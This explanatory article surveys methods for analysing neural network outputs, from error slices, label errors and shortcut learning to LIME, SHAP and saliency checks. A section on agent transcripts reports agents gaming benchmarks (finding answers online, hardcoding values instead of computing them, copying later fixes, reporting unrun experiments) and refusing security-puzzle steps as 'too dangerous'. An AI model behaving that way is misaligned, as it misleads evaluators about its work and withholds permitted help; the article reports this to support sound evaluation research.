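# Local and global analysis of neural network outputs: finding errors, biases and overfitting

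## What local and global analysis look at

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, which training adjusts using examples. Nobody can read the network's rules off these numbers, so people who want to know where it fails mostly study its outputs. Local output analysis examines one input, or small changes to it, to find out why the network gave the output it did. Global output analysis examines the outputs for many inputs to find patterns, including how often the network errs, on which inputs and in which direction. A hospital might use local analysis to investigate why a network missed one patient's tumour, and global analysis to check whether it misses tumours more often in scans from older machines. These questions need different data, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

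### Errors, biases and overfitting

Most of the methods began with classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. If a photograph gets a logit of 2.0 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", the probabilities are about 82% and 18%.

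Training uses a training set, a collection of inputs with their correct labels, and a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. With the usual loss for classifiers, the photograph above has a loss of 0.20 if it shows a cat and 1.70 if it shows a dog. Training changes the network's numbers step by step to reduce the average loss over the training set.

A low training loss may only mean memorisation: the network gets an example right because that example was in the training data. Developers therefore keep a test set of labelled examples out of training. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate two quantities that a test score tends to blur. The empirical error is the average over the n examples in the test set:

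R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the label of input xᵢ, and ℓ is the tester's chosen measure of error, which need not be the training loss. For an error rate, ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expected error, R(f), is the average of ℓ over the whole population the test examples came from. Testers can observe only the empirical error. It is a fair estimate of the expected error if the test examples are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one fixed population, and are numerous enough. Test examples that appear in the training data, a problem called contamination, are not independent of the model.

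An error is a prediction that differs from the label, so a correct prediction on a mislabelled image counts as an error. A systematic error recurs across inputs because of a shared cause. A slice is a group of inputs with a describable property in common, such as photographs with snow in them.

Bias is a consistent skew in the outputs. Examples are a classifier that outputs "cat" too often and a face-recognition system that fails more often for one group of people than for another. Statisticians use the word differently. The section *Overfitting* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines bias as the part of the test error that comes from an imperfect model, rather than from a shortage of data or noise in the world.

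The same textbook defines overfitting as prediction from regularities that appear in the training examples but not in the test examples or in the world. Its example is a website that ranks restaurants by average rating, which fills the top places with restaurants that have a single five-star review. The usual symptom is that error on the training set keeps falling during training, while error on the test set reaches a minimum and then rises. The test error may not rise, however, if the false regularity appears in both the training and test examples but not in the rest of the world.

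### One input, or which many?

Writers distinguish local from global analysis in different ways. In *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want*, MIT News describes a local explanation as one that accounts for a specific prediction, and a global explanation as one that describes the behaviour of the entire model, often using a simpler model that imitates it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) starts with a search for the input that best represents a class, and makes the search local by adding a term, η‖x − x₀‖², that keeps the result near a chosen reference input x₀. If η is too large, the search is not useful because it just returns x₀.

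A local analysis of a network's outputs studies one input, sometimes with small edits, and records the resulting scores. Much of this work produces attributions, which score each part of the input by its contribution to the output. A global analysis requires a set of inputs, and "global" has three meanings because analysts can choose from three quite different sets.

Analysts usually use a labelled test set. Each input comes with a right answer, so they can count errors and compare error rates between slices of the data. But someone has to label every input, and the set contains only inputs that someone thought to collect.

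A large unlabelled collection, such as a month of users' photographs or the log of questions to a chatbot, is closer to the inputs a network receives in use. Without labels, an analyst can't calculate an error rate, but can still measure how often each output occurs, look for groups of inputs with odd outputs, or pay people to label a small sample. Language models receive far more queries in use than in evaluation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluations at hundreds to thousands of queries and deployment at billions a day.

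The input space is the set of all inputs that the model could receive. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines it for images as every way of filling D pixels with whole-number brightness values from 0 to N. The small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset have 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels, which allows 256⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 1,889 digits. Nearly all of them look like television static. Liu and colleagues estimated how many inputs receive each logit, counting every possible image equally. Even at the logits that real digits receive, unrecognisable images far outnumbered recognisable ones, which a test set of real digits could not have revealed.

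Random noise has no labels, so *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (2023) uses human judgement as the standard. People judge inputs that a sampler finds for the model, and the paper uses their judgements to estimate precision (the share of inputs the model puts in a class that belong there) and recall (the share of inputs belonging in a class that the model puts there).

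The claim "the classifier is right 96% of the time" is incomplete unless we specify which inputs it was tested on. The same network could be right on 96% of its test set, do worse on this month's uploads, and confidently assign most of the static to some class.

### Ten thousand images

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 test photographs of animals and gets 400 wrong. Of the 10,000 photographs, 300 were taken at night, and the classifier gets 120 of those wrong.

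| Images | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| All others | 9,700 | 280 | 2.9% |
| Whole test set | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |

Night images make up 3% of the test set and 30% of the errors, but the average error rate hides this almost completely. The error rate for night images is less certain than the overall rate because there are only 300 of them. The usual 95% margin is about 5.5 percentage points either way, compared with 0.4 for the whole set. That margin is far too small to explain the gap between the 40% error rate on night images and the 2.9% rate on the rest.

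An analyst who knows nothing about the night slice might read 20 errors picked at random from the 400. The expected number of night images is 20 × 120/400, or 6. More than nine times in ten, the sample will contain between 3 and 9, so the analyst will probably notice the dark pictures. Roughly 30% of the errors come from night images, which is useful to know when deciding what to fix. But the analyst could not work out the error rate at night from the errors alone, even by reading all 400.

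To see why, imagine a test set with 3,000 night images instead of 300, still 10,000 images in all, on which the classifier makes exactly the same 400 errors. The error rate at night is now 120 in 3,000, or 4%, the same as by day, and darkness is no special problem. The analyst's pile of errors has not changed by a single picture. All the difference lies in the correctly classified images, which the analyst never opened. In general:

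error rate in a slice = overall error rate × (slice's share of errors ÷ slice's share of all images)

With 300 night images, the error rate on night images is 4% × 30/3 = 40%. With 3,000, it is 4% × 30/30 = 4%. A sample of errors shows only the slice's share of errors, not the overall error rate or the slice's share of all images.

Reading only errors can also suggest a false cause. If grass appears in half of all 10,000 images and in half of the 400 errors, the error rate is 4% both with and without grass (200 errors in 5,000 images). Grass is then common among the errors only because it is common in the images. But the analyst, who finds grass in about ten of the 20 errors, might conclude that it confuses the classifier.

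Specialists make this mistake. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) surveyed ten published error analyses and found that they used samples of 50 to 200 errors, often under 5% of the total. They then examined a network that answers questions by picking a phrase out of a Wikipedia passage. Four of the ten participants in their user study had independently suspected that "distractors" caused its mistakes. Distractors are phrases of the same type as the right answer, such as another date when the question asks for a date. This seems plausible, since the network picked a distractor in 192 of its errors, 5.7% of the total. But distractors barely affected how often it was right. When the right answer was a date, a person or some other named entity, the network picked exactly the right phrase 80% of the time, compared with 79% when the passage also contained distractors.

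Distractors could still matter in individual cases. When Wu and colleagues replaced the wrong phrase in each of the 192 errors with a meaningless symbol, the network switched to the right answer in 48% of them. This figure probably overstates the effect of distractors, because removing a wrong answer is bound to help a little anyway. The edits suggest that a distractor made the difference in many of these failures, even though the count over the dataset shows that passages with distractors are hardly more difficult than others.

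### Showing a failure and ruling one out

If the label is right, a single wrong output proves that the network can fail, but it does not show how often, so it cannot establish a bias or a systematic error by itself. Even a large number of correct outputs cannot prove that the network never fails, unless the test covered every possible input.

*Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) argues that testing ordinary software can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. One of its examples is a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. The circuit has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, about 18 million billion, which is still far fewer than the number of possible MNIST images. At some tens of microseconds per input, a complete test would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will only ever perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications, but since nobody knows in advance which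 ones, every one has to be right. Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the circuit's structure, which can't be done by studying outputs alone.

Correct outputs can set an upper limit on the error rate. If a network gives correct outputs for 10,000 inputs drawn at random from a population, then with 95% confidence its error rate in that population is below about 0.03% (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials). At a billion queries a day, an error rate of 0.03% would still mean 300,000 failures daily. The limit also applies only to the population sampled, and the sample may miss rare kinds of input. If one input in 100,000 is of a particular kind, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

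### Right answers for bad reasons

Counting errors does not reveal when a network makes a correct prediction for the wrong reason. MIT News gives the example of a network that correctly classifies a skin lesion as cancerous because of an unrelated mark that often appears in photographs of cancer. Without the mark, the network might misclassify the same lesion. A feature that predicts the label in the data but is irrelevant to the task is called a shortcut. Researchers also call relying on such a feature a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.

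*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on the Pitt corpus, a widely used set of recordings of people with and without the disease describing a picture. The network reached 97.2% accuracy when trained on the original recordings and 98.9% when trained only on the silences between words. After the researchers removed background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 82% for the full recordings and 63.1% for the silences, so the network had evidently been relying on recording conditions to identify the disease.

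The result on silences shows that a network could use the background, but not that a network trained on speech does. Another of their tests comes closer to showing this. They trained a network only on the participants' speech and then tested it on the interviewers' voices. It still picked out the participants with Alzheimer's 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% in the same test on a Mandarin dataset.

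A list of errors would not have helped here, because at 97.2% accuracy on 255 recordings it has about seven entries, and the problem was in the 248 recordings the model classified correctly. Testing on held-out recordings did not reveal the problem either, because they carried the same giveaway noise as the training recordings. The score may still have been a good estimate of accuracy on similar recordings. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, also fails to detect flawed strategies in models trained without labels, and that the errors may surface only much later, in use.

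*All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) reports similar checks on five clinical speech datasets other than the Pitt corpus. Classifiers often did as well on silence alone as on the full recordings. On TORGO, a dataset for the speech disorder dysarthria, one set of acoustic features scored 0.90 out of 1 on silence and 0.82 on the full audio, though TORGO has only 15 speakers and the test set included about three of them. On MDVR-KCL, a Parkinson's dataset, the same features did worse on silence, scoring 0.59 against 0.74. The paper's clearest evidence comes from a dataset in which every speaker stutters. Since there was no diagnosis to predict, Jouaiti and Ma had the classifier predict where each recording took place, and it scored 0.89 from the silences alone.

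## Reading individual errors

The most direct way to study a network's mistakes is to look at them one at a time. Patterson, South and colleagues (2026), in *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, describe this practice, manual error analysis, for software that extracts facts from medical records. A person examines cases where the software's output differs from the human annotation and looks for the cause. Each reading is local, but the reader then counts the causes and uses the counts to decide what to repair.

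### From a pile of errors to a repair

The classifier got 400 of 10,000 animal photographs wrong. An analyst draws 100 of these errors at random, so that the mix of causes in the sample roughly matches the mix in all 400. Errors that users complained about, or on which the network was most confident, would have a different mix.

For each photograph the analyst compares the image, the label and the prediction, and decides whether the network made a mistake at all. The label may be wrong, or the picture may be too unclear for anyone to settle. The rest are real mistakes, and the analyst gives each one a tag for its likely cause. The tags usually start as loose notes. Once they have settled, the analyst goes back over the early photographs to make sure that the same tag means the same thing throughout. The result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

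| Verdict | In the sample of 100 | Estimate for all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 12 | 48 |
| Ambiguous image | 8 | 32 |
| Mistake: too dark | 27 | 108 |
| Mistake: similar species | 20 | 80 |
| Mistake: animal partly hidden | 18 | 72 |
| Mistake: no cause found | 15 | 60 |

The estimates are rough. The 108 dark photographs could easily be 80 or 135. Still, they put a ceiling on what each repair can achieve. If adding night photographs to the training set cured every dark image, the error rate would fall from 4% to about 2.9%. Curing every hidden animal would save only 0.7 percentage points. The analyst weighs these ceilings against the cost of each repair, makes one, and then tests the network on all the images again, because a change that helps with dark photographs can spoil predictions that used to be right. (The counts rank the repairs but, as before, give no error rates.)

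The errors on dark photographs may be systematic. Patterson and colleagues consider systematic errors the most productive to work on, because one fix resolves many failures. One of their examples is a medical term missing from the system's dictionary. Random errors, such as those from novel misspellings or very rare contexts, have no single cause, and fixing them takes so many special cases that performance suffers elsewhere. Patterson and colleagues advise developers to document these errors and decide whether the remaining error rate is acceptable. Their third category is language model hallucinations, which are plausible content with no basis in the source. An invented diagnosis can read as naturally as a real one, so the reader has to check it against the patient's record.

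Systematic and random errors are hard to tell apart in practice. The 15 photographs with no known cause might share one that the eye can't see, such as a camera's compression setting. Conversely, the "similar species" tag groups 20 errors without pointing to any one fix. Each tag is a hypothesis until somebody tests it, for example by brightening the dark photographs and running the network again.

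Patterson and colleagues also warn developers not to inspect the test set while they are still changing the network. A developer who reads the test errors and then fixes them has tuned the network to those examples, and its accuracy on new data will probably be lower than its test accuracy. They recommend reading errors in a separate development set and running the test once, at the end.

### When the answer key is wrong

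Deciding whether a network made a mistake can change its score more than any repair. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s, and by 2022 the best classifiers matched its labels about 90% of the time. Each photograph has one official label, but many show several things, so earlier researchers had listed the acceptable labels for 20,000 of the images. ViT-3B, a large Google classifier, scored 96.3% by this more lenient standard, with 676 apparent mistakes. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviews all 676.

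In 221 cases the network had given an answer that no earlier panel had judged. The five authors each looked at all 221, discussed any they disagreed on, and voted. Discussion often mattered because one person noticed evidence the others had missed. They accepted "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign after recognising the city from a bridge in the background and finding photographs of its taxis online. In 140 of the 221 cases they decided that the network was right or the official label was wrong. They then went through the remaining 536 errors, including many that an earlier panel had already ruled wrong, and removed another 158 as correct, unclear or badly labelled. That left 378 real mistakes and raised the score to 97.9%.

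The panel sorted the remaining mistakes by type. In 64% of them, the network had confused two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14%, the object resembled the predicted class but belonged to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a chinchilla that the network called a hamster. About 14% seemed to be guesses from the surroundings or had no visual connection with the right answer, and the last 8% involved unusual examples of a class. The panel rated about 40% of the mistakes as major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who understood the classes, such as labelling a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle. No pair of classes accounted for more than five confusions, so cleaning up or adding data for a handful of classes would not have fixed many mistakes.

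A benchmark score measures agreement with the labels, and at high scores much of the remaining disagreement comes from faulty labels. Faulty labels also make networks harder to compare. A second classifier, Greedy Soups, scored 98.1% on the labels that the panel had corrected for ViT-3B, and 98.6% after the panel had reviewed Greedy Soups' new answers too. The comparison therefore favors a network whose answers people have reviewed over one whose answers are unreviewed.

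Re-reading only the errors can raise a score but never lower it, because when the network agreed with a wrong label, the image counted as correct and Vasudevan and colleagues never saw it. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels more broadly, in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They flagged items for which a classifier gave the official label a much lower probability than some other label. Five online workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they checked a random sample of the flagged items. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

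On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across the ten collections, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10% for QuickDraw, a large set of doodles, with about 6% for ImageNet. These are minimums because the workers saw only flagged items. When experts examined 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the classifier had not flagged, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which puts the total nearer 20%. In about half of those cases, the picture shows two classes and the label names only one, so the label is better described as incomplete than wrong.

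Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers, but it changed the ranking a lot on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a replacement label. On these images, NASNet fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks had learned to reproduce the labellers' habitual mistakes, which would be a form of overfitting to the benchmark. They may be right, but a ResNet-50 had flagged the images and proposed the replacement labels. This probably helped ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to second, and may have helped the closely related ResNet-18.

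### Reading what an agent did

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Each run produces a transcript of the agent's instructions, messages, tool calls and their results. A benchmark usually gives the run one score at the end, although the mistake that determined that score may have come dozens of steps earlier. A large evaluation also produces far more text than people can read.

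*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading some transcripts by hand before automating anything. The reader can draw them at random or choose them by score, length or error message. Some choices help find particular faults. For example, a run that stopped near its step limit may have had a broken tool, and one that succeeded in suspiciously few steps may have taken a shortcut.

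Their own example began with surprisingly low scores on a set of security puzzles. They learned only by reading the low-scoring transcripts that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or given up halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught only a few of these refusals, because the models phrased them in many ways. They therefore built a scanner, in this case a language model with written instructions for recognising four degrees of refusal.

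Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used scanners on a larger scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and scanned 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks. Some successes were not genuine. In eight runs on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online. On CORE-Bench, where the task is to reproduce results from published papers, some agents wrote plausible values into the code instead of computing them. The failures also differed in severity. An agent that gives no answer and one that pays for a flight with the wrong credit card may both score zero, but the second is much worse for the customer.

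Kapoor and colleagues also found a fault in one of the tests by analyzing the logs. TAU-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and its official code includes a scaffold, the program that supplies a model with prompts and tools. This scaffold gave the model worked examples from a file that contained tasks from the test itself. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on runs with the scaffold, and they discarded all the results. Such contamination can inflate scores, and they might have published the results if they had looked only at accuracy.

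Transcripts of successful runs help to rule out false causes. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, 98% of failed runs contained a tool error, but so did 100% of successful runs (a run counted as successful if the agent solved any part of the task). On CORE-Bench, 63% of failed runs broke an explicit instruction, compared with 28% of successful ones. This makes breaking instructions a more plausible cause of failure, but doesn't prove it. To test it, researchers would have to restore the run to the moment of the mistake, correct it and let the agent continue, which Kapoor and colleagues could not afford to do.

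### How good are automated readers?

Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of their scanner's flags by hand. People agreed with 87% of 49 flags on AssistantBench, 94% of 36 on TAU-bench and all 31 on CORE-Bench. These figures measure precision. The researchers did not measure recall, the share of real cases that the scanner caught, because finding the missed cases means reading long, unflagged transcripts.

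Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. Their scanners looked for flaws in the benchmark itself, which are the equivalent of wrong labels in a dataset. Because flaws were rare, people read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, and the researchers then corrected for the imbalance. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and people read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged ones, finding 20 flawed transcripts among the flagged and one among the unflagged. Each flagged transcript in the sample represents four, and each unflagged one represents 36, so the scanner caught an estimated 80 flawed transcripts and missed 36, a recall of 69%. Without the correction, recall would appear to be 20 out of 21, or 95%.

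After this correction, the results varied greatly. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.

| Flaw in the benchmark | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can pass by guessing | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Agent has access to the answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Answer format is unclear | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
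| Tools are broken | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Broken tools were the hardest flaw to judge, possibly because commands often fail and only someone who knows the benchmark can tell whether they were supposed to work. CORE-Bench, for instance, leaves software packages uninstalled on purpose. Even these scores may be too high, since the human graders could see the scanners' results while they worked. Still, the scanners did find real flaws. Some CORE-Bench tasks require a label from a plot, which the agent can simply read in the plotting code. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair bugs in real software, some agents had looked up the human programmers' fix in the project's later history.

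Recall also determines how many clean transcripts a tester needs before ruling out a common flaw. Mohl and colleagues assume that people catch 80% of flaws and scanners 50%. They calculate that a tester can rule out a flaw rate of 5% if human readers find nothing in about 75 transcripts, or if a scanner finds nothing in 120. The "three divided by the number of trials" rule gives the same answers. For human readers, 3 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) is 75. With the 17% recall that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had on broken tools, the tester would need about 350.

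Scanners do better when they have access to more than the transcript. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 800 transcripts of agents doing scientific research and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. An agent's report may describe an experiment that its code never ran, so they built an automated judge that could open the code, logs and data files. On 50 transcripts that experts had labelled, the judge's precision was 85% and its recall 81%. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts reached 0.85 among themselves after five rounds of discussion and revision. A single request to a language model with only the transcript scored 0.53, but the judge also had stricter instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole gap between the two.

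### More failures, worse network

Besides sampling errors at random, testers can create them by editing an image slightly, say by rotating or darkening it, and recording a failure whenever the prediction changes. A program can produce thousands of these failing inputs, and developers commonly retrain the network on them. In *See the Forest, not Trees* (2024), Yuan, Wang and Su investigated what this achieves. They tested eight image networks with 1,988 kinds of edit each, from changing the brightness to opening a mouth, and found that every kind could make the network fail.

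The number of failing inputs did not reliably indicate the number of weaknesses. When Yuan and colleagues gave the search programs more kinds of edit, the programs found no more failures, and often fewer. Programs that built new edits on top of earlier ones kept reusing the kinds that had already worked. Even after 10,000 rounds, they were still producing new failing inputs but had not found every kind of edit that could cause a failure. Dropping each kind after it first caused a failure solved this problem. The search then found all of them, usually in fewer than twice as many rounds as there were kinds.

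Counting tags in such a set of failing inputs would therefore be misleading. If 90 of 100 are rotated images, that may only show that the program searched mostly rotated images.

Retraining on the failing inputs turns this imbalance into a fault in the network. The usual method reduces the average loss over all the failing inputs, so the most common kind of edit has the most influence. Suppose there are 90 rotated images and 10 darkened ones, each with a loss of 1.0. If retraining halves the loss on the rotated images and doubles it on the darkened ones, the average falls to 0.65. If the two kinds were weighted equally, the average would rise to 1.25. In the experiments, the overall loss fell for all eight networks, but the loss rose on about 30% of the kinds of edit, which had supplied relatively few of the failing inputs.

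A higher loss doesn't always mean more wrong predictions, because the right class can lose some probability and still remain the most probable. Yuan and colleagues therefore also measured how often random edits of each kind changed the prediction. For the most damaging kind of edit, the failure rate averaged 81.2% across the eight networks before retraining and 93.0% afterwards, rising in seven of the eight. When they instead calculated the loss separately for each kind of edit and weighted every kind equally, the worst failure rate fell to an average of 62.3%, and the networks kept their original accuracy on the standard test set.

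## Explaining one wrong prediction from its input

Several methods calculate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Without such a calculation, an analyst who tags a misclassified photograph "too dark" is guessing at the cause. The methods are easiest to compare on a classifier small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a classifier tells wolves from huskies using two features. "Snow" measures how snowy the background is and "snout" how wolf-like the snout is, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

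score = 2 × snow + 1 × snout − 1

A score above zero means "wolf". One photograph shows a husky in the snow, with snow = 1 and snout = 0.2. Its score is 1.2, so the classifier labels it a wolf. Without the snow, the score would be −0.8 and the answer would be right.

### Four explanations of one husky

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input. For a photograph it works like this:

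1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with random patches greyed out, and run the network on each.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Find the weighted sum of a few patches that best matches the network's outputs.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches the copy still has, and f(z) is the network's output. The closeness weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. A limit on the number of patches in g keeps the explanation short.

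The husky image has two features, snow and the snout, so there are only four possible copies, with each feature present or absent. The score is 1.2 with both features, 1.0 with snow alone, −0.8 with the snout alone and −1 with neither. A weighted sum fits these scores exactly, so LIME gives snow a weight of 2 and the snout 0.2. For a deep network the fit is only approximate, and some causes are not located in any one part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a network labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch can explain the label.

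LIME's weights also depend on settings such as σ, which users choose by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead started from properties that attributions ought to have. The attributions should add up to the output, once we include a base value for an input about which nothing is known. A missing feature should get zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution should not fall. Only one set of attributions of this additive kind has all three properties, the Shapley values from game theory:

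φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, M is the number of features, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. This is the same as adding the features one at a time, noting how much feature i changes the output, and averaging that change over all orders. In the husky's score the order makes no difference. If the score had an extra term, snow × snout, snow would add 2 when it came first and 2.2 when it came after the snout, so its Shapley value would be 2.1. With 20 features there are over a million sets, so Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method usually estimates the values.

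The analyst still has to decide what "missing" means. If a missing feature counts as zero, as with LIME, snow contributes 2 and the snout 0.2. SHAP normally compares the input with the average over a dataset. For a weighted sum of independent features, this makes each Shapley value the weight × (value − average). If the averages are 0.5 for snow and 0.6 for snout, snow contributes 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 and the snout 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Added to the base value of 0.6, these contributions give 1.2 again. The snout's contribution changes sign because this snout is slightly more wolf-like than no snout but much less wolf-like than the average one.

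LIME and SHAP can work from outputs alone. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also uses the network's internal weights. It treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back through the layers to the pixels. A neuron j with relevance Rⱼ passes this much to its input i:

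Rᵢ←ⱼ = (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

Each input gets a share of the neuron's relevance in proportion to what it fed into the neuron. The relevances in every layer should add up to the output, but the constant term bⱼ can prevent this. For the husky, snow gets (2 / 1.2) × 1.2 = 2 and the snout gets 0.2. These add up to 2.2 instead of 1.2 because neither input receives the constant −1. Bach and colleagues allow the analyst to share the constant among the inputs. An equal split gives 1.5 and −0.3, which add up correctly, but the snout now looks like evidence against "wolf" even though it raised the score.

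A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) finds one by searching for a new input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term pulls the output towards the desired value y′, and the second keeps x′ close to the original x. The search repeats with a larger λ each time until the output is near enough to y′. The suggested distance d adds up the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. Using this distance tends to change only a few features.

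For the husky, the snow value would have to drop from 1 to just under 0.4. Changing only the snout value would mean lowering it to −1, which no animal has, but the formula doesn't exclude impossible values. If snouts varied three times as much as snow in the data, the change of 1.2 in the snout would count as 0.4, less than the 0.6 for snow, and the search would return the impossible snout. In photographs, the nearest change that flips a prediction is often a set of scattered pixel edits that people can barely see. The paper therefore requires a counterfactual to be a possible input as well as a close one, and describes the method as unreliable for images until researchers can describe what makes an image realistic.

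| Method | Snow | Snout |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values, missing means zero | 2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values, missing means average | 1 | −0.4 |
| Relevance propagation, constant left out | 2 | 0.2 |
| Relevance propagation, constant split equally | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Counterfactual | lower to just under 0.4 | no change |

Every row points to the snow, which is right. The sign of the snout depends on conventions that a coloured heatmap does not show.

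### Students and the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a real version of this example on people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, who all had some training in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky.

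| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Part of the change may come from looking at the same ten pictures twice, since no group looked again without explanations. The case was also easy because snow is visible, covers a large area and has an everyday name. Nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation.

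LIME also exposed a fault in a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. Its explanations highlighted words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues then removed many such words and retrained. Accuracy on the original test posts fell to 88.6%, but on web pages from elsewhere it rose from 57.3% to 69.0%. Here an explanation of a single post led to a fault that affected the whole dataset. It took a count over the dataset to show how common the header word was, and new data to show what relying on such words cost. (Analysts can also cluster the heatmaps of many inputs to look for recurring strategies.)

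### Do heatmaps depend on the network?

A heatmap that outlines the animal may not explain the network's prediction, because a program that only traces edges would outline it too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for this problem. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. A heatmap that stays the same can't be explaining anything the network learned.

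"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" mainly tested gradient-based methods. The gradient measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the weight test because its crisp pictures hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, was harder to judge. Its heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost immediately.

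*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends the methods that failed the weight test by showing that the test's results depend on the images. If a photograph contains a single object, a good heatmap and an edge detector may both highlight it. The paper therefore combines two objects in one image, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network was trained to recognise, and its heatmaps differed from those for a random network. So the method can show which of two objects matters, but this doesn't make its heatmaps of ordinary photographs more sensitive to the network's weights.

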